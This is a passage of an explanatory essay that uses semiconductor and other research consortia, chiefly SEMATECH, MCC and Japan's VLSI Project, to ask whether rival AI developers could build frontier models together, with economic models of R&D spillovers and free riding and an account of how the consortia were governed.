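# What industry research consortia reveal about joint frontier AI development among rivals

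## What a research consortium is, and what joint AI development would mean

A research consortium is an organisation that several firms, often rivals, fund and govern in order to do or commission shared research. The best-known example is SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". During the 1980s US chip makers lost much of their market to Japanese firms, and in 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the world's leading chip producer. In response, a group of American companies, including Intel and IBM, set up SEMATECH in 1987 to improve how they all made chips. That December Congress allowed the Defense Department to help fund it. The plan was to provide $100 million of public money a year for five years, with the members paying at least half of the budget, according to *Federal Research* (1992), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

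Some researchers and politicians want AI companies, or groups of governments, to develop the most advanced AI together, citing SEMATECH or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as precedents. How well these precedents fit depends on what "together" means. Companies can work jointly on safety, build a model jointly, or agree to slow down, and they can do any one of these without the other two.

### Precompetitive research

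Rivals who cooperate usually call the shared part precompetitive research, meaning research whose results they can share while still competing on the products built from them. William Norris, the main force behind an earlier American consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), used the word in Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* to explain what he had wanted the members to pool. Japan's VLSI Project, a chip programme of the late 1970s, limited its research to what METI, the Japanese economy ministry, calls "non-competition fields".

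Nobody can find the line between precompetitive and competitive research by looking at the research itself. William Spencer, a former head of the chip-manufacturing consortium SEMATECH, recalls in the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) that one engineer arrived with orders from her company to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". Her employer plainly thought that its manufacturing know-how was a competitive asset. Yet GAO found that once members began to talk, they discovered in many cases that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. Talking changed each firm's belief about whether the others already had the same knowledge, and a firm can correct that belief only by disclosing some of what it knows.

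In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind jointly published a method for training a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Part of the motive was safety, since the method offered a way to give a machine goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI used a later version of the method to turn a text-predicting model into ChatGPT. The work looked precompetitive in 2017, but it would be hard to describe skill at this kind of training that way now.

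The line also depends on what a firm sells. In the late 1990s several drug companies paid for a free public map of small differences in human DNA, and they too called the result "pre-competitive". *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) argues that private companies had fought patents on certain DNA sequences to protect their own position in the industry, not out of public spirit. Young biotechnology firms such as Incyte, whose business was patents, were meanwhile filing claims on sequences by the thousand. Drug companies used those sequences as inputs and preferred not to pay for them.

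For the same reason, it matters whether cooperation is horizontal, between firms selling competing products, or vertical, between firms and their suppliers or customers. SEMATECH began with mainly horizontal work and soon turned to vertical work with the makers of chip-making equipment. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this change as crucial. Many of the biggest AI partnerships today are largely vertical, with an AI developer renting computing power from a cloud company, so they are weak evidence that two developers would open their work to each other.

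### Forms of cooperation, from shallow to deep

Firms can cooperate without exposing much, or they can expose nearly everything. Roughly in order of depth, the options are these:

1. Publishing. A firm releases results to everyone and owes its rivals nothing further. The benefit that rivals get without paying is a spillover.
2. Exchanging warnings. Firms tell one another about a danger, such as a trick that makes a model give out weapons instructions, without explaining how their own products work.
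3. Common tests. Firms agree on how to measure something. SEMATECH's members compared about 50 performance figures anonymously, CSIS reports, so that each company could recognise only its own. One learned that it was paying more for electricity than any other member and got its rates cut.
4. Shared research. Firms pay for projects, and often staff them, and all of them use the results. For the VLSI Project, five competing companies and a state laboratory sent researchers to a single joint laboratory, as the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* recounts. Here free riding becomes a serious worry: a firm may take the benefit of the shared work while contributing less than its share, or nothing.
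5. Shared infrastructure. Partners build a facility that none of them would build alone, and each may still run its own experiments in it. CERN's particle accelerators are the usual example.
6. One jointly built product. Partners design, pay for and own a single thing. Intelsat, an organisation of states that ran communications satellites, did this.

The chip consortia mostly stayed in the middle of this range. SEMATECH's charter barred it from producing chips for commercial sale. EUV LLC, a later venture that Intel led, built a complete prototype machine for printing chips, but most of its members wanted to buy such machines and did not sell them. Chip makers sometimes developed actual products with rivals, but in groups of two or three firms rather than the dozen or more that worked together on methods, standards and equipment. GAO lists a 1992 agreement between IBM, Toshiba and Siemens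 to develop a new memory chip together, and another between Advanced Micro Devices and Fujitsu to develop, make and market one.

Joint frontier development means that two or more developers or states build one frontier model or programme together. Shared research and shared infrastructure count only when they serve such a model or programme, so a data centre where four companies each train their own model does not qualify. Publishing research, sharing warnings and using common tests do not count either. This excludes most joint safety work, which takes one of those forms or is shared research on safety methods that each company then applies to its own models.

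Training an AI model produces a file of weights, the numbers that make up the model, and whoever has the file can run and alter the model. Partners who built a model together would also have to decide who holds a copy of the weights, and what happens to that copy when a partner leaves. The chip makers faced this problem only in a mild form, because a manufacturing method is of little use to a firm without a factory and engineers who can make it work.

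An agreement to slow down doesn't fit in this ranking by depth, because it need not involve sharing anything. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, the economists Flamm and Wang distinguish between firms sharing research results and firms coordinating how much research each of them does. A promise to delay a training run or cap its size is coordination. Five companies could agree on a common safety test without slowing down, or pause for six months without sharing any findings. Because SEMATECH's members wanted to catch up with Japan, their experience is decent evidence about sharing but poor evidence about restraint. Competitors who agree to hold back a product also give more grounds for antitrust suspicion than competitors who share a laboratory.

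### Seven cases

Five ventures between companies and two between states cover most of this range. MCC's work was the closest to AI. According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, its founders set it up largely in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government AI programme. MCC also had its own AI projects. It funded one of them, Cyc, for at least ten years in an attempt to write down human common sense in a form that a computer could use. EUV LLC worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine circuits with light of very short wavelength. VerWey (2024) notes in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that all of today's most advanced AI chips depend on this technique.

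| Venture | Dates | Members | Budget | Purpose | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI Project (Japan) | 1976–1980 | Five electronics firms and two of their joint ventures | About 73bn yen in total, 29bn of it public, per METI | Methods for making finer chip circuits | Ended in 1980; became a model for later consortia |
| MCC (US) | 1982 to early 2000s | Ten firms at first, later 20 | About $55m a year around 1990, nearly all private, per National Academies | Long-range computer research | Lost members and funding, then closed |
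| SEMATECH (US) | From 1987 | 14 US chip makers in 1988 | About $200m a year, half of it federal at first, per Flamm and Wang | Better chip manufacturing | Federal money ended in fiscal 1996; became International SEMATECH in 1999; a research centre in Albany later absorbed it |
| EUV LLC (US) | 1997–2004 | Intel, then also AMD, Motorola, Micron, IBM, Infineon and ASML | $250m, all private, per VerWey | Proving extreme ultraviolet lithography | Delivered a prototype and closed; the Dutch firm ASML later became the only supplier |
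| SNP Consortium | From 1999 | Ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, at first | $44m over two years | Free map of single-letter differences in human DNA | Released 1.8 million differences against a target of 300,000 |
| Intelsat | 1964–2001 as a body of states | A small group of states at first, over 100 by the end | Capital from members, broadly in line with their use | Worldwide satellite communications | Became a private company in 2001 |
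| CERN | From 1954 | 12 European states at first, about twice as many now | Over 1bn Swiss francs a year | Particle physics | Still running |

Sources differ on some of these budgets. The National Academies put SEMATECH's budget in the early 1990s at $225 million a year, not $200 million. Intel announced $250 million over three years for EUV LLC, but the venture lasted longer, and Sandia Lab News, the newsletter of a government laboratory that did some of the work, later called it a $300 million programme.

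The gap in the DNA project's funding figures is easier to explain. The SNP Consortium (1999) budgeted for $3 million from each of ten companies and $14 million from the Wellcome Trust, a total of $44 million. Relias Media's *New stops mapped on the genomic road* later counted 13 companies. If the newcomers paid the same fee, the total would be $53 million. That fits the figure of more than $50 million in *Openness as infrastructure*, an article on open scientific data that also reports the final count of 1.8 million SNPs.

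### What frontier AI takes, and who makes it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. The developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and feeds it a huge quantity of text, computer code and images. Software repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer then trains the model on tasks and on judgements of its answers, until it can hold a conversation, write programs or carry out a long piece of work.

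Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a town. It also takes data, some from the public internet and some licensed or made for the purpose. It requires people who know which small choices will ruin a run of that size, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. A leading developer spends billions of dollars a year, far more than even SEMATECH's budget.

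Partners could pool money and chips most easily. Data is harder to pool because it may be subject to licences or contain customers' secrets. Staff may be the hardest. MCC's founders had planned to borrow researchers from the member companies, but the companies would not lend their best ones.

In late 2026 the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX, the owner of the Grok models, also compete near the frontier. In China the main developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and all three have released model weights for anyone to download. The field is small enough for a consortium to cover most of it, as SEMATECH did in semiconductors, where its members held about 80 percent of US chip-making capacity.

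People who want these developers to pool their work usually give one of two reasons. One is cost, because rivals buy the same kinds of chips and repeat many of the same experiments, including failed ones. Spencer says chip makers had been working separately on the same problems and saved a great deal of time and money by solving them jointly.

The other reason is safety. A developer that expects a rival to release first has a motive to cut its testing short. A joint programme would remove that motive among its members, though not between members and outside developers. It would also let the best safety researchers from several companies work on one system.

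These reasons can conflict. If pooling makes a given level of capability cheaper, that level probably arrives sooner, leaving less time for safety work unless the partners spend their savings on it. The company consortia provide evidence mostly about cost, because their members wanted better chips, faster computers or a gene map soon, and none joined out of fear that what they were working on might arrive too early.

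## Why rivals pool research, and how free riding arises

A chip maker in the mid-1980s could have complained that a dozen competitors were paying for the same manufacturing experiments, or that those competitors soon benefited from its own experiments without paying for them. Pooling research can help with both problems, but it should push spending in opposite directions. Firms can get the same results for less money when they stop repeating one another's work, while firms that have held back because their results leak should spend more once the others share the cost.

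*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) distinguishes two explanations of SEMATECH. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members pool research to avoid repeating one another's work. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, they bind one another to pay for research whose benefits spill over to other firms. A consortium can do both, and free riding can undermine either.

### Repeated work and leaking benefits

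One of SEMATECH's first priorities was to shrink the lines etched on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Every member needed to know which new machines could do this. SEMATECH bought and tested machines and shared what it learned, so members did not each have to run the same trials.

Flamm and Wang describe a case in which firms do more research overall when they avoid repeating each other's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each need the results of the same three preliminary projects, at $10 million apiece, before spending another $10 million on a product of their own that will bring in $35 million. Alone, each firm would spend $40 million to earn $35 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work evenly and share the results, each spends $25 million and both go ahead.

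Not all repetition is wasteful. Katz and Ordover (1990) point out in *R&D Cooperation and Competition* that two teams with the same goal may be pursuing it independently, in which case merging them saves little. When nobody knows which method will work, a second team improves the odds that at least one will succeed.

A firm could also avoid repeating work by buying a licence from the rival that did it first. Katz and Ordover explain why firms often can't rely on this. A buyer can't tell what an idea is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it may have no need to pay. Bargaining can also lead firms to duplicate research. Suppose some research costs $6 million and would be worth $10 million to each of two firms that sell in different markets. They would do best to pay for it once. But if one firm waits to buy a licence, the other can charge it nearly the full $10 million. The firm that waits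 gains almost nothing, so each firm spends its own $6 million. If they instead agree before the research begins, they can settle how to split the cost while neither has a result the other needs.

Leakage is a different problem, because the research may not happen at all. The Congressional Budget Office looked at this while Congress was deciding whether to fund SEMATECH. Its report, *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), explains that many chip firms put great effort into copying other companies' products. This pushed research money towards radically new devices with designs that a firm could protect, and away from manufacturing methods, which others could pick up fairly easily. Chip makers spent only $200 million to $300 million a year to improve those methods, and their equipment suppliers spent about $500 million.

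A firm can earn far less from its research than the research is worth to society. Katz and Ordover cite Bernstein and Nadiri's estimates for 1981, which put society's return on research at roughly double the firms' own return in chemicals and about ten times in scientific instruments. Leakage seems to have mattered less at the consortium MCC, whose members mainly wanted to split the cost of research. MCC later sold licences to outsiders, and Katz and Ordover reason that outsiders would hardly have paid for results that were leaking anyway.

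### A model of two firms

Whether pooling makes rivals do more research or less depends on how much of their research leaks to each other. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents a model that gives the exact level of leakage at which the effect reverses.

Two firms sell the same product. Its price is P = a − bQ, where Q is their combined output, so the price falls as they sell more. Before any research, each unit costs A to make. Firm i's research, x_i, lowers its unit cost by x_i, and its rival's research, x_j, lowers it by a further βx_j, so firm i's unit cost is A − x_i − βx_j. The spillover, β, ranges from 0, where a firm gains nothing from its rival's research, to 1, where it gains as much as from its own. Research costs each firm γx²/2, so doubling research quadruples its cost.

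The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. To solve such a model, one starts from the end. Given both research levels, and with each firm choosing its output in competition with the other, firm i produces

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

The term (2β − 1)x_j captures the effect of the rival's research on firm i. In this market, a firm's output rises by 2/(3b) when its own unit cost falls by one, and drops by 1/(3b) when its rival's unit cost falls by one. One unit of research by the rival lowers the rival's cost by 1, which hurts firm i, and lowers firm i's cost by β, which helps it. The net effect on firm i's output is (2β − 1)/(3b), so the rival's research harms firm i if less than half of the benefit leaks, helps it if more than half leaks, and has no net effect at exactly half.

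Now go back to the choice of research. A firm that decides alone counts only what its research does for its own sales, which is the (2 − β) in the formula. Firms that set their research jointly, to make their combined profit as large as possible, also count the effect on the partner. They add (2β − 1) to (2 − β) and get (1 + β). Each firm's research is then:

- decided alone: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))
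- decided jointly: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

The formula for joint research is the same as the one for separate research, except that (1 + β) replaces (2 − β), so the two are equal when β = 0.5. Below that point, partners do less research than they would separately, because each firm's research would hurt the other. Above it, they do more, because each benefits from the other's research.

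If a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2, then 4.5bγ = 9. With a small leak, β = 0.2, a firm deciding alone does 180 / (9 − 2.16) = 26.3 units of research, and a firm deciding jointly with its rival does 120 / (9 − 1.44) = 15.9. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, alone | Research per firm, jointly | Combined output, alone | Combined output, jointly | Profit per firm, alone | Profit per firm, jointly |
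|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 | 87.7 | 79.4 | 1,231 | 1,323 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 1,481 | 1,481 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 87.7 | 104.2 | 1,616 | 1,736 |

At β = 0.8, cooperation raises research by nearly 80 percent, and customers get more of the product at a lower price. At β = 0.2, it cuts research by 40 percent, and customers get less at a higher price. The firms' profits rise in both cases, so rivals' eagerness to pool research is no evidence that pooling will produce more of it.

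If the firms also agree on how much to sell, customers lose even when the leak is large. At β = 0.8, research rises further, to 37.8 per firm, but combined output drops to 84.0, less than the firms would sell with no cooperation.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1990 correction to the article, also titled *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, lists factors that raise β. General, precompetitive research leaks more than work on a particular product, and research leaks more easily between makers of standardised goods. β also depends on the contract, and is 1 among partners who share a laboratory and communicate perfectly. For frontier AI developers, β is hard to guess. Departing staff, published papers and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) raise it, while secrecy about training methods lowers it.

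The figures for β = 0.8 are also somewhat suspect. Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, argues that the model is of doubtful validity when spillovers are large, because research then has increasing returns across the two firms. At β = 1, for example, two laboratories that spend $1 million each reduce both firms' costs by about 41 percent more than a single laboratory that spends $2 million, because the model adds their results together as if they never duplicated each other's work.

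### Shared laboratories, with and without commitment

In Kamien, Muller and Zang's 1992 model, spending leaks between firms instead of results, so the returns to a firm's own money and to its rival's money diminish together. The model also includes a joint laboratory, which the two-firm model above lacks, and every member receives the laboratory's results in full. Members either decide individually how much to contribute to the laboratory or jointly commit to the contributions that maximize their combined profit.

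*Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2005) turns a two-firm version into a game for economics students. The price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 25 to produce before research. Research lowers a firm's unit cost by the square root of the research spending it benefits from. The table assumes that firms with separate laboratories don't benefit from each other's research, while firms with a shared laboratory both benefit fully from its work. The cost cuts are calculated from the spending figures.

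| Arrangement | Research spending per firm | Cut in each firm's unit cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate laboratories, each firm sets its own budget | 18.4 | 4.3 | 23.0 |
| Separate laboratories, firms agree their budgets | 3.5 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Shared laboratory, voluntary contributions | 1.8 | 1.9 | 29.9 |
| Shared laboratory, committed contributions | 9.2 | 4.3 | 32.1 |

The firms put hardly any money into the voluntary laboratory. Each dollar lowers the rival's costs exactly as much as the contributor's, so contributing gives a firm no advantage over its rival, and each would rather the other paid. The committed laboratory cuts costs as much as two competing laboratories for half the money, because the firms pay for each piece of research only once.

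In the table, each shared laboratory ties with one of the separate arrangements only because nothing leaks between the separate laboratories. If half of each firm's spending leaked, separate laboratories would achieve a cut of 3.0 whether or not the firms agreed on their budgets. The voluntary laboratory would then be the worst of the four arrangements and the committed one the best, which is the general ranking that Flamm and Wang report. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, add that full sharing with coordinated investment gives customers lower prices than sharing alone, coordination alone or no cooperation.

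Students at the University of Amsterdam who played the game were less selfish than the equations predicted. In the voluntary laboratory they put in 6.9 on average, almost four times the predicted amount but about half of the 13.3 they spent when they had separate laboratories. When they could make binding agreements, they put in 18.4. The students who made agreements also sold less than expected given their low costs, 5.6 units instead of 7.0. At a summer school where most of the players were Dutch government officials, Goeree and Hinloopen saw hints that some pairs who had met to discuss research then set their output jointly too.

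### Members who give too little

SEMATECH required each member to contribute 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. Irwin and Klenow argue that a consortium formed to avoid duplicate work needs a minimum like this, because otherwise its members would contribute almost nothing and free ride on the others.

Suppose a consortium has fourteen equal members and the government matches every dollar they pay. If each member puts in a dollar, the consortium does $28 of research, and all fourteen can use it. If one member alone puts in an extra dollar, the consortium does only $2 more. Consortium research is also worth less to a firm than research it chooses for itself. Irwin and Klenow calculate that a dollar of it must replace well under 36 cents of in-house research, since otherwise the members would have stopped doing their own. The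 extra dollar therefore buys its contributor less than 72 cents' worth, and the firm does better to spend that dollar on its own research. But the members as a group come out well ahead when all of them have to pay. Even if a dollar of consortium research replaced only 5 cents of a firm's own, each member would get $1.40 of value for its required dollar.

SEMATECH's dues weighed more heavily on small firms: a company with chip sales of $50 million would have paid 2 percent of them, and one with sales of $3 billion only half a percent. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small firms said they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers to work at SEMATECH's Texas site for a year or more. A minimum payment stops small members from free riding, but it also keeps out some small firms, which can then wait for the results to spread.

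MCC tied benefits to payments more closely. Its members paid a general fee and a further fee for each research programme they chose to join. Those who paid for a programme saw its results before other members, and could use them without royalties up to a limit that depended on how much they had contributed. This arrangement works only for results that a consortium can withhold from some of its members, and it gives up part of the saving from letting everyone use the same research.

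A member can also pay its dues in full and then leave once it has what it wants. SEMATECH required two years' notice, which kept money coming in for projects already under way, but Irwin and Klenow still count the right to leave as a weakness. A firm has a reason to leave if it expects the others to keep funding research whose results leak to outsiders.

Members' contributions of talent and ideas are much harder to measure than their contributions of money. Cabral (2000) quotes an earlier warning by Shapiro and Willig that a partner may send "less able personnel" or withhold its most advanced technology, which no schedule of dues can prevent. A consortium can depend less on staff borrowed from members if it has a large research staff of its own, as MCC did, but Katz and Ordover report that the goals of MCC's staff drifted somewhat from those of the member firms.

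Japan's VLSI Project seems to have handled free riding better. Katz and Ordover found no evidence that any company's research team relied on the others to do the work. They suggest that the division of work may have helped, since each laboratory had a distinct task and drew its director and most of its staff from one company, so poor work would have been easy to trace. They give more weight to the prospect of future projects. The five firms had cooperated before and expected to do so again, often in programmes subsidised by MITI, then Japan's industry ministry. MITI could leave a firm out of the next programme, as it had left the electronics company Oki out of this one, so a firm that cheated its partners risked losing later projects as well as their goodwill. Rivals without such a history, or without a ministry that hands out future subsidies, would have less to lose by sending their second-best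 people.

### Firms that wait outside

The simplest way for a company to free ride is never to join. Katz and Ordover point out that the more a consortium's results are likely to leak, the less reason a firm has to join. They also doubt the popular belief that American firms would cooperate widely if only antitrust law let them. U.S. Memories, a plan for computer companies to make memory chips jointly, collapsed because many leading firms preferred to keep buying from their existing suppliers.

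SEMATECH discouraged free riding by giving its members early access to new technology. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH also licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, after which other American firms could license it for a nominal royalty. Webre described the benefit as a head start rather than a monopoly, and expected the technology to reach all chip makers eventually, both American and foreign. In an industry where being early is very valuable, a year's lead can justify the dues even if everyone catches up afterwards.

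The sales ban was unpopular with outsiders, who had to wait for new equipment, and with the equipment makers, who lost a year of sales to them. SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. Members kept the right to get new equipment first, which in practice put them six to nine months ahead. SEMATECH later dropped the exclusive licences too.

Three of SEMATECH's fourteen members left in the early 1990s. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving. Irwin and Klenow date Harris's announcement to January 1993, whereas Flamm and Wang put all three departures in 1992. All three companies complained that SEMATECH was giving cash to equipment companies instead of pursuing its original aim of developing processes for making more advanced chips. Spending on projects with equipment makers did rise, from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of SEMATECH's $233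 million budget in 1991.

The three firms complained about the direction of research, not about free riding, but the new direction also reduced the disadvantage of being an outsider. Members can keep a process developed in their laboratory to themselves for a while, but anyone can buy a better machine once it is on sale, and the one-year ban on selling to outsiders had just ended. A chip maker could now leave, save its dues and get the same machine some months later. The firms did not give this as a reason, so it is only a guess that it influenced them.

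Early access for members also weakens one argument for public funding. If the government funds manufacturing research because it benefits the whole industry, delaying that benefit for non-members reduces what the public gets. SEMATECH needed some exclusivity to attract members and some openness to justify its federal grant, and the 1991 changes moved it towards openness.

Matching funds are the natural remedy when no rule can confine the benefits of research to members, since they pay members for research that will help everyone. They also increase what each member gains from the others' payments. With matching, a dollar from one member funds $2 of research. If a second member gets 60 cents of value from each of those dollars, it gains $1.20 from the first member's payment. In the notation of the two-firm model, β is then above 1, a possibility that Flamm and Wang point out.

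Even with matching funds, though, members still have a reason to contribute too little. On Irwin and Klenow's figures, matching raises a firm's return on each extra dollar it volunteers from less than 36 cents to less than 72 cents, so the firm still loses money. SEMATECH would therefore have needed compulsory dues with or without the federal grant, but it is less clear whether it needed the grant. When federal funding ended in 1996, the members kept paying and contributed more than they had before. By then, however, they had a working organisation and nearly a decade of experience with one another, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would have started without public money.

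Free riding takes another form when firms agree to slow down their research. Katz and Ordover note that if some firms jointly cut research to slow technical progress, they benefit every firm in the industry, including those that made no promise. An outsider can continue at full speed against slower competitors. Early access to results can't solve this problem because the agreement produces no joint results. Members of such an agreement would want as many firms as possible to join, while SEMATECH's members wanted an advantage over firms outside the consortium.

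### What the models leave out

Both models assume that every firm in the industry joins. SEMATECH never came close to including every firm in the world market, and it turned away the American operations of the Japanese firms Hitachi and NEC. When some firms stay outside, the outcome depends on how they respond, and Katz and Ordover warn that total research spending won't show whether society is better off. Kamien and Zang found that two competing ventures can sometimes do better than a single one.

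Membership can also be partial in that firms keep their own laboratories. IBM, for example, was working with Siemens on a generation of memory chips that SEMATECH had not yet reached. Katz and Ordover argue that if SEMATECH had tried to slow its research, some members would have stepped up their work elsewhere. This makes the fall in research at β = 0.2 less likely in practice if the consortium leaves its members free to do their own work, as SEMATECH did.

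The models also leave out any race to finish first. A firm that does slightly less research than its rival ends up with slightly higher costs. Katz and Ordover examine the opposite case, in which one firm wins a patent and the others may be worse off as a result. In that case, joint decisions tend to reduce research when the firms are close rivals and the winner can keep its discovery to itself, and to increase research when discoveries leak. A reduction isn't necessarily bad, because firms in a race can spend more than the prize is worth to society. Katz and Ordover say it is easy to build models in which the reduction is beneficial and others in which it is harmful, and that theory alone cannot settle which is right.

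Finally, the models include only gains and losses to the firms and their customers. A large, publicly funded consortium can hurt companies that did not join by drawing government support away from them and steering research towards its members' needs. SEMATECH's members wanted work on mass-produced memory chips, while the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, also wanted work that would help makers of custom chips. Their disagreement delayed federal funds in 1988.

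The product may also injure people who neither make it nor buy it. Neither economic model accounts for such harm, and in both, cheaper production always benefits customers. Someone who expects frontier AI models to endanger the public would have to subtract that harm from the benefits before using either result. The committed laboratory, which gets the most research out of each dollar, might then be the worst arrangement instead of the best.

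## Who governs and pays: SEMATECH, MCC and Japan's VLSI Project

Once a consortium has set each member's dues, someone still has to decide how to spend the money. At SEMATECH the member companies decided, though the government paid half the cost. At MCC each member chose which research to fund. In Japan a ministry brought the companies together and helped run the VLSI Project.

### Founders and threats

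In the mid-1970s Japan was opening its computer market to foreign firms, and its government feared that Japanese computer makers would not survive. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) describes the VLSI Project as the government's response. Much of the push came from the industry ministry, MITI, and from NTT, then the state telephone company. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba took part, and Ham and colleagues say the government coerced them.

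Within a few years American firms had the same fear of Japan. In 1982 William Norris, the head of the computer maker Control Data, gathered executives from rival companies, and the companies founded MCC with their own money. Its first chief executive was Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency.

SEMATECH was a response to American chipmakers' weakness in manufacturing. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that American firms were developing new chips as fast as anyone could but were not good at making them. By his account, American factories got 80 to 90 percent of their wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, to the end of the production line, while Japanese factories got 98 percent. With the same equipment, a Japanese plant turned out two to three times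 as many wafers in a given time.

Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor urged other chipmakers to act together. According to Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, the industry's trade association polled its members in June 1986 and approved the founding of SEMATECH in March 1987. Between those dates, a Defense Department advisory panel warned Congress that the decline of the chip industry threatened national security, and someone leaked its report to the press.

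Until then, Moore said, chip makers had wanted the government only as a customer. Clark McFadden, the lawyer who chaired the session, doubted that SEMATECH would have formed without federal involvement, which he thought added urgency and made most companies feel that they could not risk being left out. That is one participant's opinion, but it suggests that public money, besides paying for research, can help convince each firm that the others will join, an effect missing from the economic models.

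### Who chose the research

SEMATECH's board was made up of people from the member companies and one non-voting member from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The board set general policy and picked the chief executive. According to CSIS, a technical board below it set research priorities, and narrower boards advised on particular projects. Member companies held every seat on these technical boards.

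The government paid half of SEMATECH's costs but had little say in its research. Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme. Federal money came as grants, which, unlike a procurement contract, did not tie SEMATECH to fixed targets. SEMATECH had to write an operating plan each year in consultation with the secretary of defense, and GAO reviewed its progress annually, but the agreement with DARPA named no technical goals.

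DARPA could still threaten to withdraw its funding. SEMATECH began work without a full-time leader, and in late spring 1988 DARPA told the board to appoint a chief executive or lose the money. Intel co-founder Robert Noyce took the job that summer.

CSIS and Benzmiller judge this arrangement differently. CSIS credits the loose grants with letting SEMATECH change course as the industry changed, and thinks fixed targets would very likely have broken it up. Benzmiller, who interviewed people involved on the government side, concludes that the government gave up the right to set the agenda and so got no tangible return of its own. The government had wanted work on custom chips, which the military uses in small numbers, and on advanced lithography.

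Both can be right, because SEMATECH was free to follow its members' interests, and the government gained only where its interests matched theirs. They sometimes did match. CSIS notes that SEMATECH later widened its work to include flexible manufacturing of custom chips. But a government that funded a group of AI developers to improve safety would run the same risk if the developers alone chose the projects.

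Each shareholder company had a seat on MCC's board, but the way MCC raised money limited what the board could decide. MCC divided its research into programmes on chip packaging, software, computer-aided chip design and advanced computer architecture, the last of which included the AI work. A member had to join at least one programme and could ignore the others.

This spared firms from paying for work they did not want, and it probably helped MCC recruit companies with little in common, from chip makers to defence contractors. But it left MCC with a weak common agenda. A programme could continue only while enough firms funded it, and two companies in different programmes might share almost no research. SEMATECH's members all paid for the same plan, so they had to argue about its direction. MCC's members could more easily avoid such arguments because they could stop paying for the parts they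 disliked, but this made long projects harder to sustain.

Senior executives of the five companies sat on the board of Japan's VLSI Project, and a former MITI official managed the project. The ministry's influence came from its ability to leave a company out of the next subsidised programme, rather than from votes.

### Borrowed engineers and shared laboratories

SEMATECH had 650 to 700 employees in its early years. About 220 of them were engineers on loan from member companies, usually for 6 to 30 months. Many were among their companies' best, CSIS reports, partly because Noyce and his successor, William Spencer, kept pressing members to send good people. The companies also wanted to get their money's worth. An engineer on loan to the lithography programme, for instance, was responsible for getting its results to the member companies that needed them. Their companies respected these engineers,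 so they could persuade their employers to use what SEMATECH had developed.

They also caused problems. Few had ever run a budget, and some brought pet projects from their own companies that were unrelated to SEMATECH's strategy. SEMATECH had to set up an investment council to stop managers from fighting over contracts.

MCC had less success in borrowing people, and Inman hired most of his researchers from outside the member companies. That gave MCC its own capable staff, but it also meant that few people took new knowledge back to a member company when a project ended. Product divisions had to adopt work they had not asked for, from researchers they did not know, on technology that might be many years from sale. Benzmiller reports a general perception that MCC delivered less than people had expected.

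Some of MCC's research reached the market through new companies. Cyc, a project to encode common-sense knowledge, became a separate firm, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. Another new company, Pavilion Technologies, sold neural-network software for running industrial plants. MCC might have done better with more staff borrowed from its members, but it is hard to be sure, because its research was further from products than SEMATECH's, and such research is slow to produce usable results whoever does it.

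In the VLSI Project's joint laboratory, about 100 researchers worked on problems that every chip maker faced, such as drawing very fine lines and growing better silicon crystals. Most of the project's money went to laboratories that the member companies ran in two groups, one made up of Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other of NEC and Toshiba. These laboratories worked on chips and processes closer to the companies' own products.

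So the joint laboratory, which foreigners admired most, was the smaller part of the project. All five rivals shared the general work but kept the work closest to sale among two or three firms. Nobody has established which part mattered more. Ham and colleagues warn that even the whole project's effect on Japanese chip makers is far from clear, and NTT was sponsoring its own chip projects at the same time.

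### SEMATECH turns to its suppliers

SEMATECH's founders planned to spend $200 million a year, half of it public money, and expected to learn by making chips together. They intended to run two production lines, one using memory-chip technology from IBM and the other using a different kind from AT&T.

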